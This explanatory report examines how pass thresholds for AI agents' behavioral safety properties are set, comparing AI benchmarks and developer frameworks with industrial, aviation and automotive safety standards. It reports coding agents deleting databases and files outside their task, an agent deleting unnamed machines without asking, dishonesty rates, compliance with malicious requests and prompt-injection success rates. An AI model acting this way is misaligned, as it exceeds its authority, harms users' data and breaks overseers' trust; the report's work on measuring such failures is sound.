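# How Pass Thresholds for Behavioral Safety Properties in AI Standards Should Be Set

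## What is a pass threshold, and what must it state?

A pass threshold is the test result that a system must reach to pass a standard. Engineers have used such thresholds for decades, and legislators now expect them for artificial intelligence. *Article 9* of the EU's AI Act requires testing of high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit their purpose, but it gives no number. The thresholds discussed here are for AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using software tools. A standard for agents has to cover forbidden conduct as well as wrong answers.

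Suppose a standard contains the clause "the agent shall comply in at least 99% of episodes". Two laboratories could test the same agent against this clause and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake, because the clause does not specify what the agent must comply with, what an episode is, or who judges compliance. One laboratory might run 50 episodes of routine tasks, while the other runs 5,000 episodes designed to provoke errors. The 99% could refer to the episodes in the test or to everything the agent will do once in use. Deleting a scratch file and deleting a customer database would each count as one failure. The clause also does not specify whether a pass still holds after the developer replaces the underlying model.

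A hypothetical example shows how much these gaps matter. A company runs a coding agent for 1,000,000 episodes a year, and in each episode the agent performs about 200 actions, such as editing a file or running a command. It must not delete or overwrite data outside its task. If its true compliance rate is 99% of episodes, it breaks the rule in about 10,000 episodes a year, or 27 a day. Reducing that to 100 a year would require 99.99% compliance. At the 99% rate, if each violating episode contains one forbidden deletion, the agent breaks the rule in one action out of 20,000, so a developer could describe the same conduct as 99.995% compliance per action.

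Real coding agents do fail in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public AI incident monitor, describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that misinterpreted a routine task and erased a rental management platform's production database and every backup. The platform was down for 30 hours.

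### The terms behind the clause

A behavioral safety property is a statement about what an AI system does or does not do that someone can check against a record of its actions. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) likewise defines behavioral properties through a system's observed inputs and outputs, independently of its internal structure. "The agent deletes no file outside the project folder" is such a property, but "The agent respects the user's data" becomes one only when someone specifies which entries in the record would contradict it. A property can also concern the order of events. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that never calls its deletion tool before its backup tool.

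The phrase "outside its task" in the running example still needs a definition. An agent tidying a folder may find a colleague's notes in it, and the standard has to state whether those notes are part of the task. The agent's technical permissions do not answer that question. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* recounts how the investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his computer while running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in full-access mode. The agent had permission to delete the files in that mode, but deleting them was not part of its task.

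An action is one step by which an agent affects its surroundings. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a call to a tool, a programming interface or a physical actuator. An episode is one complete run of an agent on one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial" and distinguishes it from the task, so five attempts at repairing the same login page are five episodes. The distinction matters because a model's output varies between runs, so an agent may complete a task cleanly in one episode and wrongly delete something in another.

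An opportunity is a point in an episode at which the agent could violate the property. An agent writing a new function in an empty folder has almost nothing to destroy, while an agent merging two versions of a program as the user edits the files may have several opportunities within minutes. Almost any agent would score close to 100% on a test made up mostly of tasks in empty folders.

A violation is an event in which the agent breaks the property. Stopping to ask the user is not a violation, so an agent can pass a task in *BARC-Bench* (2026), a test of ordinary requests with risky consequences, either by completing it safely or by deferring to the user. An agent that gets little done can therefore score high on safety. In the data-overwriting test reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites and 0.44 for avoiding them while also completing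 the task correctly.

The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an episode contains a violation. A program can compare the files before and after the episode, which guards against an agent that wrongly reports having restored something. A language model can read the whole transcript and judge whether a deletion was within the scope of the task. The two methods can give different results. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, computes one rate from calls to a predefined set of unsafe tools and another from a language model's verdict on each whole episode. If an agent wipes a folder with a tool outside that set, only the language model can detect it.

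The test distribution is the population of situations from which the test episodes come, and it can move a result by more than any plausible change to the agent. On conversations that OpenAI selected for their difficulty, GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed sexual content in about 5% of cases. When OpenAI replayed a roughly representative sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the same model, the forecast was 0.07% of turns, some seventy times lower. The overwriting score of 0.83 also comes from a hard test, in which OpenAI planted user changes in the agent's path. It does not mean that the model overwrote data in 17% of ordinary sessions. (Nor does it describe the newest models: OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions.)

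An evaluator who knows how often each situation occurs in use can correct for a test that over-represents some of them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes the method, which weights the result for each class of situation by its modelled probability. Suppose half the coding agent's test episodes involve unsaved user edits, and the agent commits violations in 5% of those episodes and 0.2% of the rest. The raw violation rate is 2.6%. If only 2% of real episodes involve unsaved edits, the weighted rate is about 0.3%.

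### Violation and harm

A violation may or may not cause harm. The GPT-5.6 system card describes a case in which a user authorized an agent to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent could not find them, so it deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. The violation occurred as soon as the agent deleted a machine the user had not named, but whether anyone was harmed depended on what was stored there. Harm can also occur without a violation, for instance when a user names the wrong database and the agent deletes it as instructed.

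It is better for a pass threshold to count violations than harm, because violations depend on the agent, while the size of the damage depends largely on luck and on whether other people kept backups. Incident monitors tend to start from the harm. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), for example, classes the deletions that users reported as an incident because the harm was realized. A threshold must still account for how severe the possible damage is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use one score for the share of tasks without a violation, whether or not any harm is visible, and another for the severity of the violations that did occur. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, since an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes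 a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

### True, observed and tolerable rates

Much confusion about thresholds comes from using "the violation rate" for three different numbers. The true violation rate is the probability of a violation per stated unit, such as an episode, across the whole test distribution, and nobody can observe it directly. The observed rate is the number of violations in a test divided by the number of episodes tested. The tolerable rate is the highest true rate that a standard allows, and it comes from a decision about harm, which testing cannot replace.

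The tolerated rate, the true rate and the observed rate can all differ for the same agent. A standard might set the limit for a coding agent at 100 violations a year, a rate of 0.01% per episode. The agent's true rate might be 0.5%, which is 50 times the limit. A laboratory that runs 100 episodes would still have a 61% chance of seeing no violations.

| True violation rate per episode | Violations in 1,000,000 episodes | Chance that 100 test episodes are all clean |
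|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 61% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 37% |
| 2% | 20,000 | 13% |
| 3% | 30,000 | 5% |

An observed 100% is thus compatible with a wide range of true rates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards institute, draws a related distinction between a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions and its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, adds that the margin of uncertainty is larger for the wider population because the choice of questions also introduces chance. A standard for agents is nearly always about the wider population, since no user will repeat the laboratory's own tasks.

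Statisticians handle the gap between observed and true rates with an upper confidence bound. This value is computed from the test data by a method whose result falls below the true rate in only a small, stated share of tests, such as 5%. Loosely, it is the highest true rate that is still plausible given the data. For trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect, the medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* approximates the upper bound at 95% confidence as 3 divided by the number of patients. For 0 violations in 100 independent episodes, the bound is about 3%, so the true rate could still be high enough to produce 30,000 violations a year.

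The 95% is how often the method's bound would be correct over many tests, not the probability that this particular agent's rate is below 3%. The confidence level is a choice, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that works for other levels. The same 100 clean episodes give a bound of 2.3% at 90% confidence and 4.5% at 99%. A laboratory that could choose the level after the test could therefore turn a fail into a pass.

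An agent passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is at or below the tolerable rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies the reliability of trained decision-making policies, uses this rule and finds that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. Everyday engineering advice is often looser. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests running a task 10 to 50 times and requiring success on every run if the task is safety-critical. Even if every run succeeds, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 26% after ten runs and about 6% after fifty.

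### The parts of a complete threshold

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, study the AI Act's demand for an "appropriate level of accuracy" and conclude that an acceptance threshold makes sense only together with the choices of metric, of balance between metrics and of test data that come before it. The same holds for conduct. A threshold for a behavioral safety property is complete when it states:

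- the property, in words that would lead two experts to the same verdict on the same episode, including awkward cases such as files that the agent itself created;
- the unit counted, whether action, episode, hour or opportunity;
- the tolerable rate for each severity class, meaning each group of violations with consequences of similar gravity, so that a lost draft and a lost production database do not share one allowance;
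- the confidence with which the test must show that the true rate is no higher than the tolerable one;
- the test distribution and the grader;
- what follows a failure, and what follows a change to the system.

A threshold has to limit retests or count the failed ones, because otherwise a developer can repeat the test until an unchanged agent passes. Suppose a coding agent has a true violation rate of 2% and must complete 100 episodes without a violation. It has a 13% chance of passing on one attempt, but a 76% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with fresh episodes. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) ties evaluation results to decisions an organization may make, such as blocking the deployment, reducing the agent's autonomy, sending cases to human review or rolling back a change.

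Even a small change to a system can matter. Anthropic points out that testing an agent means testing the model together with the software that gives it tools and instructions. OpenAI evaluated and deployed earlier models with additional prompting meant to prevent overwriting, then trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without it. If a customer had removed that prompting from one of the earlier models, the published score would have been for a different system from the one the customer was running.

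## Which numeric thresholds do AI standards and developers use now?

Few organizations publish a numeric threshold for AI behavior. Most of those that do either based it on what current systems achieve or gave no reason for it. The most detailed thresholds are for chatbots answering single questions, and they don't apply well to agents such as the coding agent in the running example.

### AILuminate's grades for chatbots

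AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI tests. A tester sends a chatbot prompts written to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. The chatbot answers each prompt once, and a group of language models marks the answer as violating or not. MLCommons keeps 12,000 prompts per language private for the official test and publishes another 12,000 for practice.

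The score is the percentage of responses that the grader marks as violating. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, convert this score into one of five grades. Four of them depend on a ratio:

relative ratio = the system's percentage of violating responses ÷ the reference system's percentage

A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", a ratio from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and anything from 3 upwards "Poor". The top grade, "Excellent", ignores the ratio and requires violating responses to at most 0.1% of prompts, which is 12 responses in the official test. (MLCommons' own page puts the goal at under 0.1%, so a system with exactly 12 would pass on one wording and fail on the other.)

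Ghosh and colleagues build a composite reference system from the two systems that score best on the benchmark among those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. They use the worse of the two scores, both overall and for each hazard, which guarantees that at least two such systems earn "Good" or better. They chose this method to tie the grades to systems that are well tuned for safety and widely available with present technology.

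They give a different reason for the 0.1% goal, which is that no system they had tested came close to it and they wanted to encourage progress. They describe the multiples 0.5, 1.5 and 3 in words, such as "substantially more violating responses than the reference" for "Fair", but do not estimate the harm each would allow.

A relative grade changes when the reference changes. For example, the reference system might give violating responses to 2% of prompts, and two years later a better pair of small models might lower that to 0.8%.

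| Grade | Violating responses, reference at 2% | Violating responses, reference at 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | up to 0.1% | up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | up to 1% | up to 0.4% |
| Good | between 1% and 3% | between 0.4% and 1.2% |
| Fair | from 3% to below 6% | from 1.2% to below 2.4% |
| Poor | 6% or more | 2.4% or more |

A chatbot that gives violating responses to 2.5% of prompts would fall from "Good" to "Poor" without any change in its behavior. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and regard the rising bar as an advantage. A rising bar is reasonable for a buyer choosing between this year's products, but less suitable for a standard meant to limit harm, because "Good" permits a different amount of harm each year. If the best two small models gave violating responses to 10% of prompts, a chatbot with a rate of 14% would still be rated "Good".

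"Very Good" also stops being a separate grade once the reference rate falls to 0.2%, because its cutoff, half the reference rate, is then 0.1%, the same as the cutoff for "Excellent".

Grader errors distort a relative grade less than an absolute limit. Ghosh and colleagues designed their grader to miss as few violations as possible, which gives it a high rate of false alarms. The false alarms also inflate the reference system's score, so much of the error cancels out in the ratio. With an absolute limit, the error doesn't cancel out. If a grader wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless responses, a chatbot that never misbehaved would score 0.5%, five times the limit for "Excellent". Even for the relative grades, Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error can span more than one grade.

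All of these percentages describe a fixed set of prompts. Ghosh and colleagues expect a skilled attacker who adapts to a particular model to get unsafe responses much more often. In preliminary work for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of optimization. The 0.1% goal therefore does not transfer to the coding agent. AILuminate counts single answers to provocative questions, whereas a violation in 0.1% of the agent's episodes would mean 1,000 forbidden deletions a year during ordinary work.

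### Standards written for agents

In December 2025 MLCommons published a separate scheme for agents. McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*, rate an agent on one task at a time, such as booking flights, and move it up through a series of levels:

- R0, research grade: research benchmarks suggest that the agent may be able to do the task.
- R1, capable: the agent can do the task in usual circumstances.
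- R2, bounded: it stays within its intended task.
- R3, confidential, controlled and robust: it protects private data, acts at the user's direction and copes with unusual circumstances. Testers can examine these three properties in parallel.
- R4, secure: it resists attack and misuse.
- R5, reliable: it behaves consistently and helpfully, and can explain its actions.

The coding agent's rule against deleting data outside its task belongs mainly to R2. R3 is also relevant, because a controlled agent must get the user's explicit consent before taking an irreversible action.

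An agent moves up a level by meeting "reliability thresholds" for the principles at each level, but version 0.1 gives no general value for them. It gives only example figures, in mock statements of future results that an airline considering a booking agent might see. In these statements, customers successfully make bookings 99.9% of the time, and the agent chooses the low-risk action for ambiguous requests 99.9% of the time. For customers with physical disabilities and allergies, the figure is 99%. McGregor and colleagues do not explain why this figure is lower. A threshold based on harm would probably be higher for these customers, since an error over an allergy can be worse than an ordinary booking error.

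The mock statement for R2 has no percentage, only a promise that the agent will not attempt any bookings beyond those of the airline. No finite test could support that promise, because an agent with no violations in testing could still have a low but nonzero violation rate.

McGregor and colleagues also set no numeric threshold for deciding which tasks are ready to move from R0 to R1. For three of the four tasks they examined, they looked at how often an agent succeeds in four consecutive runs. They concluded that agents for mobile phone support still fail too often over four interactions, but did not say what failure rate would be acceptable. Succeeding in four consecutive runs is much harder than succeeding in one. If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time completes four in a row only 66% of the time, and it needs a 99.75% success rate on each run to complete four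 in a row 99% of the time.

For the remaining task, running a simulated vending machine business, they measured profit against a $10,000 target. They call this target arbitrary and use it only to signal that someone should look more closely.

Leaving the thresholds open is defensible in a first draft whose stated purpose is to gather feedback, especially since the ladder is meant to cover tasks as different as stocking a corner shop and managing investments. But until someone sets them, two laboratories can disagree about whether an agent has reached R2, just as they could over the clause "at least 99% of episodes".

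The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) already certifies agents against its private standard, AIUC-1. It issues a certificate after accredited auditors have assessed an agent's controls and AIUC has run its own technical tests. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reprints the requirements from the standard's July 2026 release. AIUC submitted the document to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

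The standard requires adversarial testing, including attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions, at least every quarter. Outside experts must also test at least every three months for harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, invented facts, and tool calls that take unauthorized actions or reach restricted information. The tool-call test would cover the coding agent's deletions. However, none of these requirements specifies how many unauthorized actions an agent may take in the test and still receive a certificate.

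Only one percentage in AIUC-1 concerns test results. AIUC requires formal approval for some changes to a system, such as those that move performance on evaluations by 10% in either direction. This would be a poor trigger for rare violations. If the coding agent's compliance fell from 99.9% to 99% of episodes, its score would move by less than 1%, but its forbidden deletions would rise tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000 a year.

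AIUC leaves the decision about acceptable risk to the organization that deploys the agent. In its example of an agent that might issue unauthorized refunds, the test report records the acceptance criteria, and the financial institution decides whether the result falls within its risk appetite. AIUC also advised the Financial Stability Board to avoid universal numerical thresholds when defining how material or critical a use of AI is. This caution is reasonable because the same violation rate can be harmless in one business and ruinous in another. However, the certificate alone does not give buyers a violation rate to compare with the harm they can bear.

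### Developers' limits and reported rates

Most developers' published thresholds concern what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with policies for managing severe risks. These policies typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025), for example, defines "critical capability levels", and it added "tracked" levels in April 2026. A model may cross a capability threshold because it could help someone build a weapon, even if it has never done so. A pass threshold for conduct instead limits how often a model does something forbidden.

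xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is an exception, because for a time it set numeric limits on conduct. In a draft from February of that year, xAI (2025) had only placeholders. Beside a test of practical virology knowledge, the draft gave the threshold as "X%", with 15% as an example, next to an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists. This was a limit on capability, with human experts as the point of comparison.

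In August, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) announced quantitative thresholds, and two of them concerned conduct. Both were still in force in December, when xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced it:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, on an internal benchmark that xAI developed with the biosecurity organization SecureBio.
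- The model must have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions.

xAI called these its "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment but gave no reason for either value. The limit on dishonesty is very loose. A model could contradict its own beliefs in 49% of the test questions and still pass. Grok 4 had a dishonesty rate of 43%, so the limit sat a little above what the company's own model achieved, whether or not xAI chose it for that reason.

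*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the two thresholds nearly meaningless because meeting them provides little evidence of safety. The post also objects to how xAI applied the dishonesty limit to Grok Code Fast 1, a model for coding agents. xAI argued that the model's MASK results were not a serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant, but the published limit contained no such exception.

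As that objection shows, even a badly chosen number is useful, because outsiders can compare a company's decision with its rule. They can no longer do this for xAI, which dropped both limits in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026 and set no other numeric limit on conduct (xAI, 2026). The company now compares risks with "risk tiers", adds a safety margin, and bases the final decision partly on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

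Even while the limits applied, xAI did not always report results in a form that readers could check against them. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) gives a dishonesty rate of 27% on MASK, well under the 50% limit, but does not mention the limit. For restricted chemical and biological knowledge, it states only that a filter refuses "almost all" direct requests, which could mean that the filter lets through 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000.

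No limit applied to the agent results. Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of the requests in AgentHarm, a test in which users ask an agent to do openly malicious jobs such as fraud. On AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, the attacks succeeded 33% of the time.

Reported rates can also be too imprecise for a strict threshold. xAI reports a violation rate of 0.00 for Grok 4.20 on several thousand harmful requests in ordinary chat. Rounded to two decimal places, 0.00 could mean any rate below 0.5%. For the coding agent, a rate just under 0.5% of episodes would mean almost 5,000 violations a year, so a reported rate of 0.00 would not be enough to show that the agent met a limit of 100.

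The same system card shows how much a comparison depends on its reference. In an automated audit of how often its models cooperate with misuse in chat, xAI found violation rates of 14% for Grok 4.20, 19% for Grok 4 and 33% for Grok 4.1. On AILuminate's scale, Grok 4.20 would be "Good" with Grok 4 as the reference and "Very Good" with Grok 4.1. Neither comparison settles whether 14% is low enough, because that depends on a tolerable rate, which someone has to set, preferably before seeing the result.

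### Law and official standards

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to set criteria but does not supply numeric values. The natural place for those values would be the harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write to give the Act's requirements technical detail.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can also sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Under Measure 4.1, each developer defines and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The measure calls for measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, and developers may add the model's behavioral tendencies to them. A developer could therefore include a maximum rate of unauthorized deletions, but the measure does not require one.

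METR (2025) has published a sample framework, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, that developers can adapt. It combines example wording with placeholders and includes a step for determining whether a risk is acceptable. Like AILuminate, it includes comparison with an existing model, in a section on "similarly safe or safer models". xAI's 2026 framework borrows the Code's terminology, including the language of risk acceptance, but xAI has removed the only numbers its framework had.

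In the United States, NIST has an AI Agent Standards Initiative. AIUC's definition of agents draws on NIST's description, but AIUC cites no tolerable violation rate from NIST.

In a December 2025 assessment of developers' safety frameworks, every developer scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether a test result should have stopped a release, although a low score does not mean that a developer's models behave badly.

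The table sets out the main criteria and the reasons their publishers give.

| Criterion | What it counts | Number | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate, "Excellent" | Violating responses to single prompts | At most 0.1% | To encourage progress beyond current systems |
| AILuminate, other grades | Violating responses relative to the reference system | Boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times the reference | To reflect safe and widely available systems; none for the multiples |
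| Maturity Ladder v0.1 | Performance on principles for one task | No general figure; 99% and 99.9% in mock statements | None for the mock figures |
| AIUC-1 | Frequency of outside testing | At least every 3 months; no pass mark in the requirements | The deploying organization decides what risk to accept |
| xAI, 2025 | Answers to restricted biology and chemistry queries | Fewer than 1 in 20 | None |
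| xAI, 2025 | Dishonest answers on MASK | Fewer than 1 in 2 | None |
| xAI, June 2026 | Risk tiers and overall judgment | No numeric limit on conduct | The decision should weigh all available evidence |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 4.1 | Criteria that each developer defines | None prescribed | Each developer must justify its own criteria |

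## How did aviation, nuclear and industrial standards arrive at their numbers?

The older safety standards include the reasoning behind their limits. Engineers start with the level of harm that a regulator or company will tolerate and work backwards to a failure rate for each piece of equipment. Nuclear regulators, for instance, start from a limit on one person's yearly risk of death. The arithmetic for chemical plants and aircraft is simple enough to redo here. Much of the reasoning also works for AI agents, but the resulting numbers are much harder to apply to software.

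### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people from dangerous machinery and processes. Its numerical targets apply to safety functions. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes a safety function as the ability to prevent a hazard from starting, or to detect its onset and then end it, reach a safe state or limit the consequences. For example, a device that closes a feed valve when a chemical tank is 95% full performs a safety function. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs) for these functions, and SIL 4 is the strictest.

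Each level has two scales. A low-demand function acts no more than once a year, as an emergency shutdown might, so engineers state the average probability that it fails dangerously when needed. A high-demand function acts more often, and a continuous one keeps the process safe at all times, so for these engineers state dangerous failures per hour. The table takes the two scales from *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, which reproduces them from the standard, and the risk reduction factors from the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024).

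| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Low demand: risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
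| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The per-demand and hourly scales roughly agree for a function that faces about one demand a year. If it fails on one demand in ten, it fails dangerously about once in 88,000 hours, which is close to the upper limit for SIL 1 on the hourly scale. The lower limits for SIL 4 cap the performance that can be claimed under the standard at one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands or in a billion hours.

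To assign a level, engineers first list the ways in which the process could hurt someone. For each hazard they settle on a tolerable rate, estimate how often the process will go wrong, and give credit for protections that already exist. The safety function has to supply the risk reduction that is still missing. The automation company Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reprints the IEC's formula for low-demand functions:

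required probability of failure on demand = tolerable hazard rate ÷ demand rate

The hazard rate is how often the hazardous event happens despite the safety function. The demand rate is how often the process calls on the function.

The Safety Critical Systems Handbook's *Answers to Examples* works through a case in which the tolerable risk of a death is 10⁻⁵ a year, or one in 100,000 years. An uncontrolled process failure kills someone only if two other conditions hold, with chances of 1 in 2 and 1 in 5, so one such failure in ten is fatal. The tolerable rate of uncontrolled failures is therefore 10⁻⁴ a year. The process fails 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. Dividing 10⁻⁴ by 0.05 gives 0.002, so the protection system may fail on at most 2 demands in 1,000, and the requirement is SIL 2.

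The result depends on every input. The Handbook's next exercise has ten sources of risk in the same place and gives each a tenth of the allowance. With the other figures unchanged from the first exercise, the protection system could fail on only 2 demands in 10,000, and the requirement would rise to SIL 3.

The formula also assumes that the process and its protection fail independently. If one power cut can both upset the process and disable the shutdown valve, the valve is most likely to be out of action when it is needed. Engineers then have to add these shared failures to the hazard rate.

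### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

The best-known number in safety engineering is aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition, meaning a state of the aircraft's systems that would kill several people. Its history appears in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator. The British aviation authority began the derivation in the 1960s, when it was certifying Concorde:

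1. It put the rate of severe accidents at about 1 per million flight hours.
2. It estimated roughly that the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of these accidents. All catastrophic system failures together should therefore happen less than once in 10 million hours.
3. Adding up the probability of every such failure proved impractical, so it assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. One hundredth of 10⁻⁷ is 10⁻⁹.

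None of these inputs is precise. JAR-25's *AMJ 25.1309*, an earlier European counterpart to the FAA's guidance, starts from the same accident rate and calls the assumption of 100 conditions arbitrary. With 1,000 assumed conditions, the limit would be 10⁻¹⁰.

The other limits follow an inverse relation, in which graver failures must be rarer.

| Failure condition | Effect on passengers | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
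|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

Each step up in severity lowers the permitted probability by a factor of 100. The FAA's revised rules, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), added a separate "hazardous" class and brought American requirements closer to European ones.

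Engineers check the catastrophic limit by calculating the probability from the failure rates of parts, not by flying an aircraft for a billion hours. In one of the FAA's examples, a backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having failed unnoticed, and the remaining component fails once in a million flight hours. The chance of losing both is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. As in a chemical plant, the multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent.

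The FAA applies the number only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard and does not treat it as a goal for the accident rate. A calculated 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The rule also forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable. The FAA keeps the Concorde values because aircraft designed with this combination of fail-safe design, judgment and calculation have been acceptably safe in service. Decades of flying therefore support the number better than its derivation does, and a first standard for AI agents will have no such record.

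### How car makers grade hazards

Under the automotive standard ISO 26262, engineers assess risk by imagining a malfunction in a particular driving situation and grading it in three ways. The standard does not use a target accident rate.

| Grade | Severity of injury | Exposure to the situation | Controllability by those involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
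| 1 | Light or moderate | Very low probability | At least 99% of drivers avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe, survival probable | Less than 1% of operating time | At least 90% avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | 1% to 10% of operating time | Fewer than 90% avoid harm |
| 4 | (no such grade) | More than 10% of operating time | (no such grade) |

The three grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* lists four levels, from A to D, the strictest. When no grade is 0, their sum reproduces the standard's table: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For sums below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. Sudden full braking on a motorway might score 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, which would make it ASIL D. If 99% of drivers could avoid harm, the controllability grade would fall to 1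 and the level to B.

Exposure measures how often cars are in the situation, controllability measures what people can do about the malfunction, and engineers assume in the analysis that the malfunction has happened, so none of these grades is a failure rate for software. The ASIL then determines how carefully engineers must work. For software at ASIL D, the standard highly recommends tests showing that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome on its own. The standard does set numeric targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D.

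### Why the numbers apply to hardware and not to software

IEC 61508 and aviation make the same division between hardware and software, which people who borrow SILs for AI most often miss. Random hardware failures happen when, for example, a relay wears out or radiation upsets a chip. Engineers cannot predict which relay will fail next, but they can observe thousands of relays and measure how many fail per million hours. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or construction. A program with such a mistake fails every time the triggering conditions recur, and so does every copy of it.

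IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic, and Lundteigen and Rausand describe the ranges in the SIL table as measures for random hardware failures. Meeting the target failure measure is also only one of three requirements the equipment maker ABB lists for achieving a SIL. The others are an architecture that can tolerate faults and "systematic capability", which depends on how engineers designed and built the function. A shutdown system with a calculated failure probability of 0.005 does not reach SIL 2 if its developers ignored the required methods.

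Software gets its safety integrity level (SIL) from the methods used to develop it. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity* explains that software has no SIL in isolation, and that "SIL 2 software" is shorthand for software developed with techniques suitable for a SIL 2 safety function. The FAA similarly lets manufacturers rely on a controlled development process, because it accepts that nobody can exhaustively test a complex system. The process must be more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm.

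Aviation's software guidance, DO-178C, goes further. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes its warning that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". According to DO-178C, the available methods for predicting software reliability from development data did not give trustworthy results.

IEC 61508 gives statistics a larger role. It recommends probabilistic testing, and highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4. An informative (non-binding) annex sets out how much operating history previously developed software would need. At 95% confidence, the software would need 300 demands without a failure for SIL 1 and 300,000 for SIL 4. A continuous SIL 4 function would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of operation.

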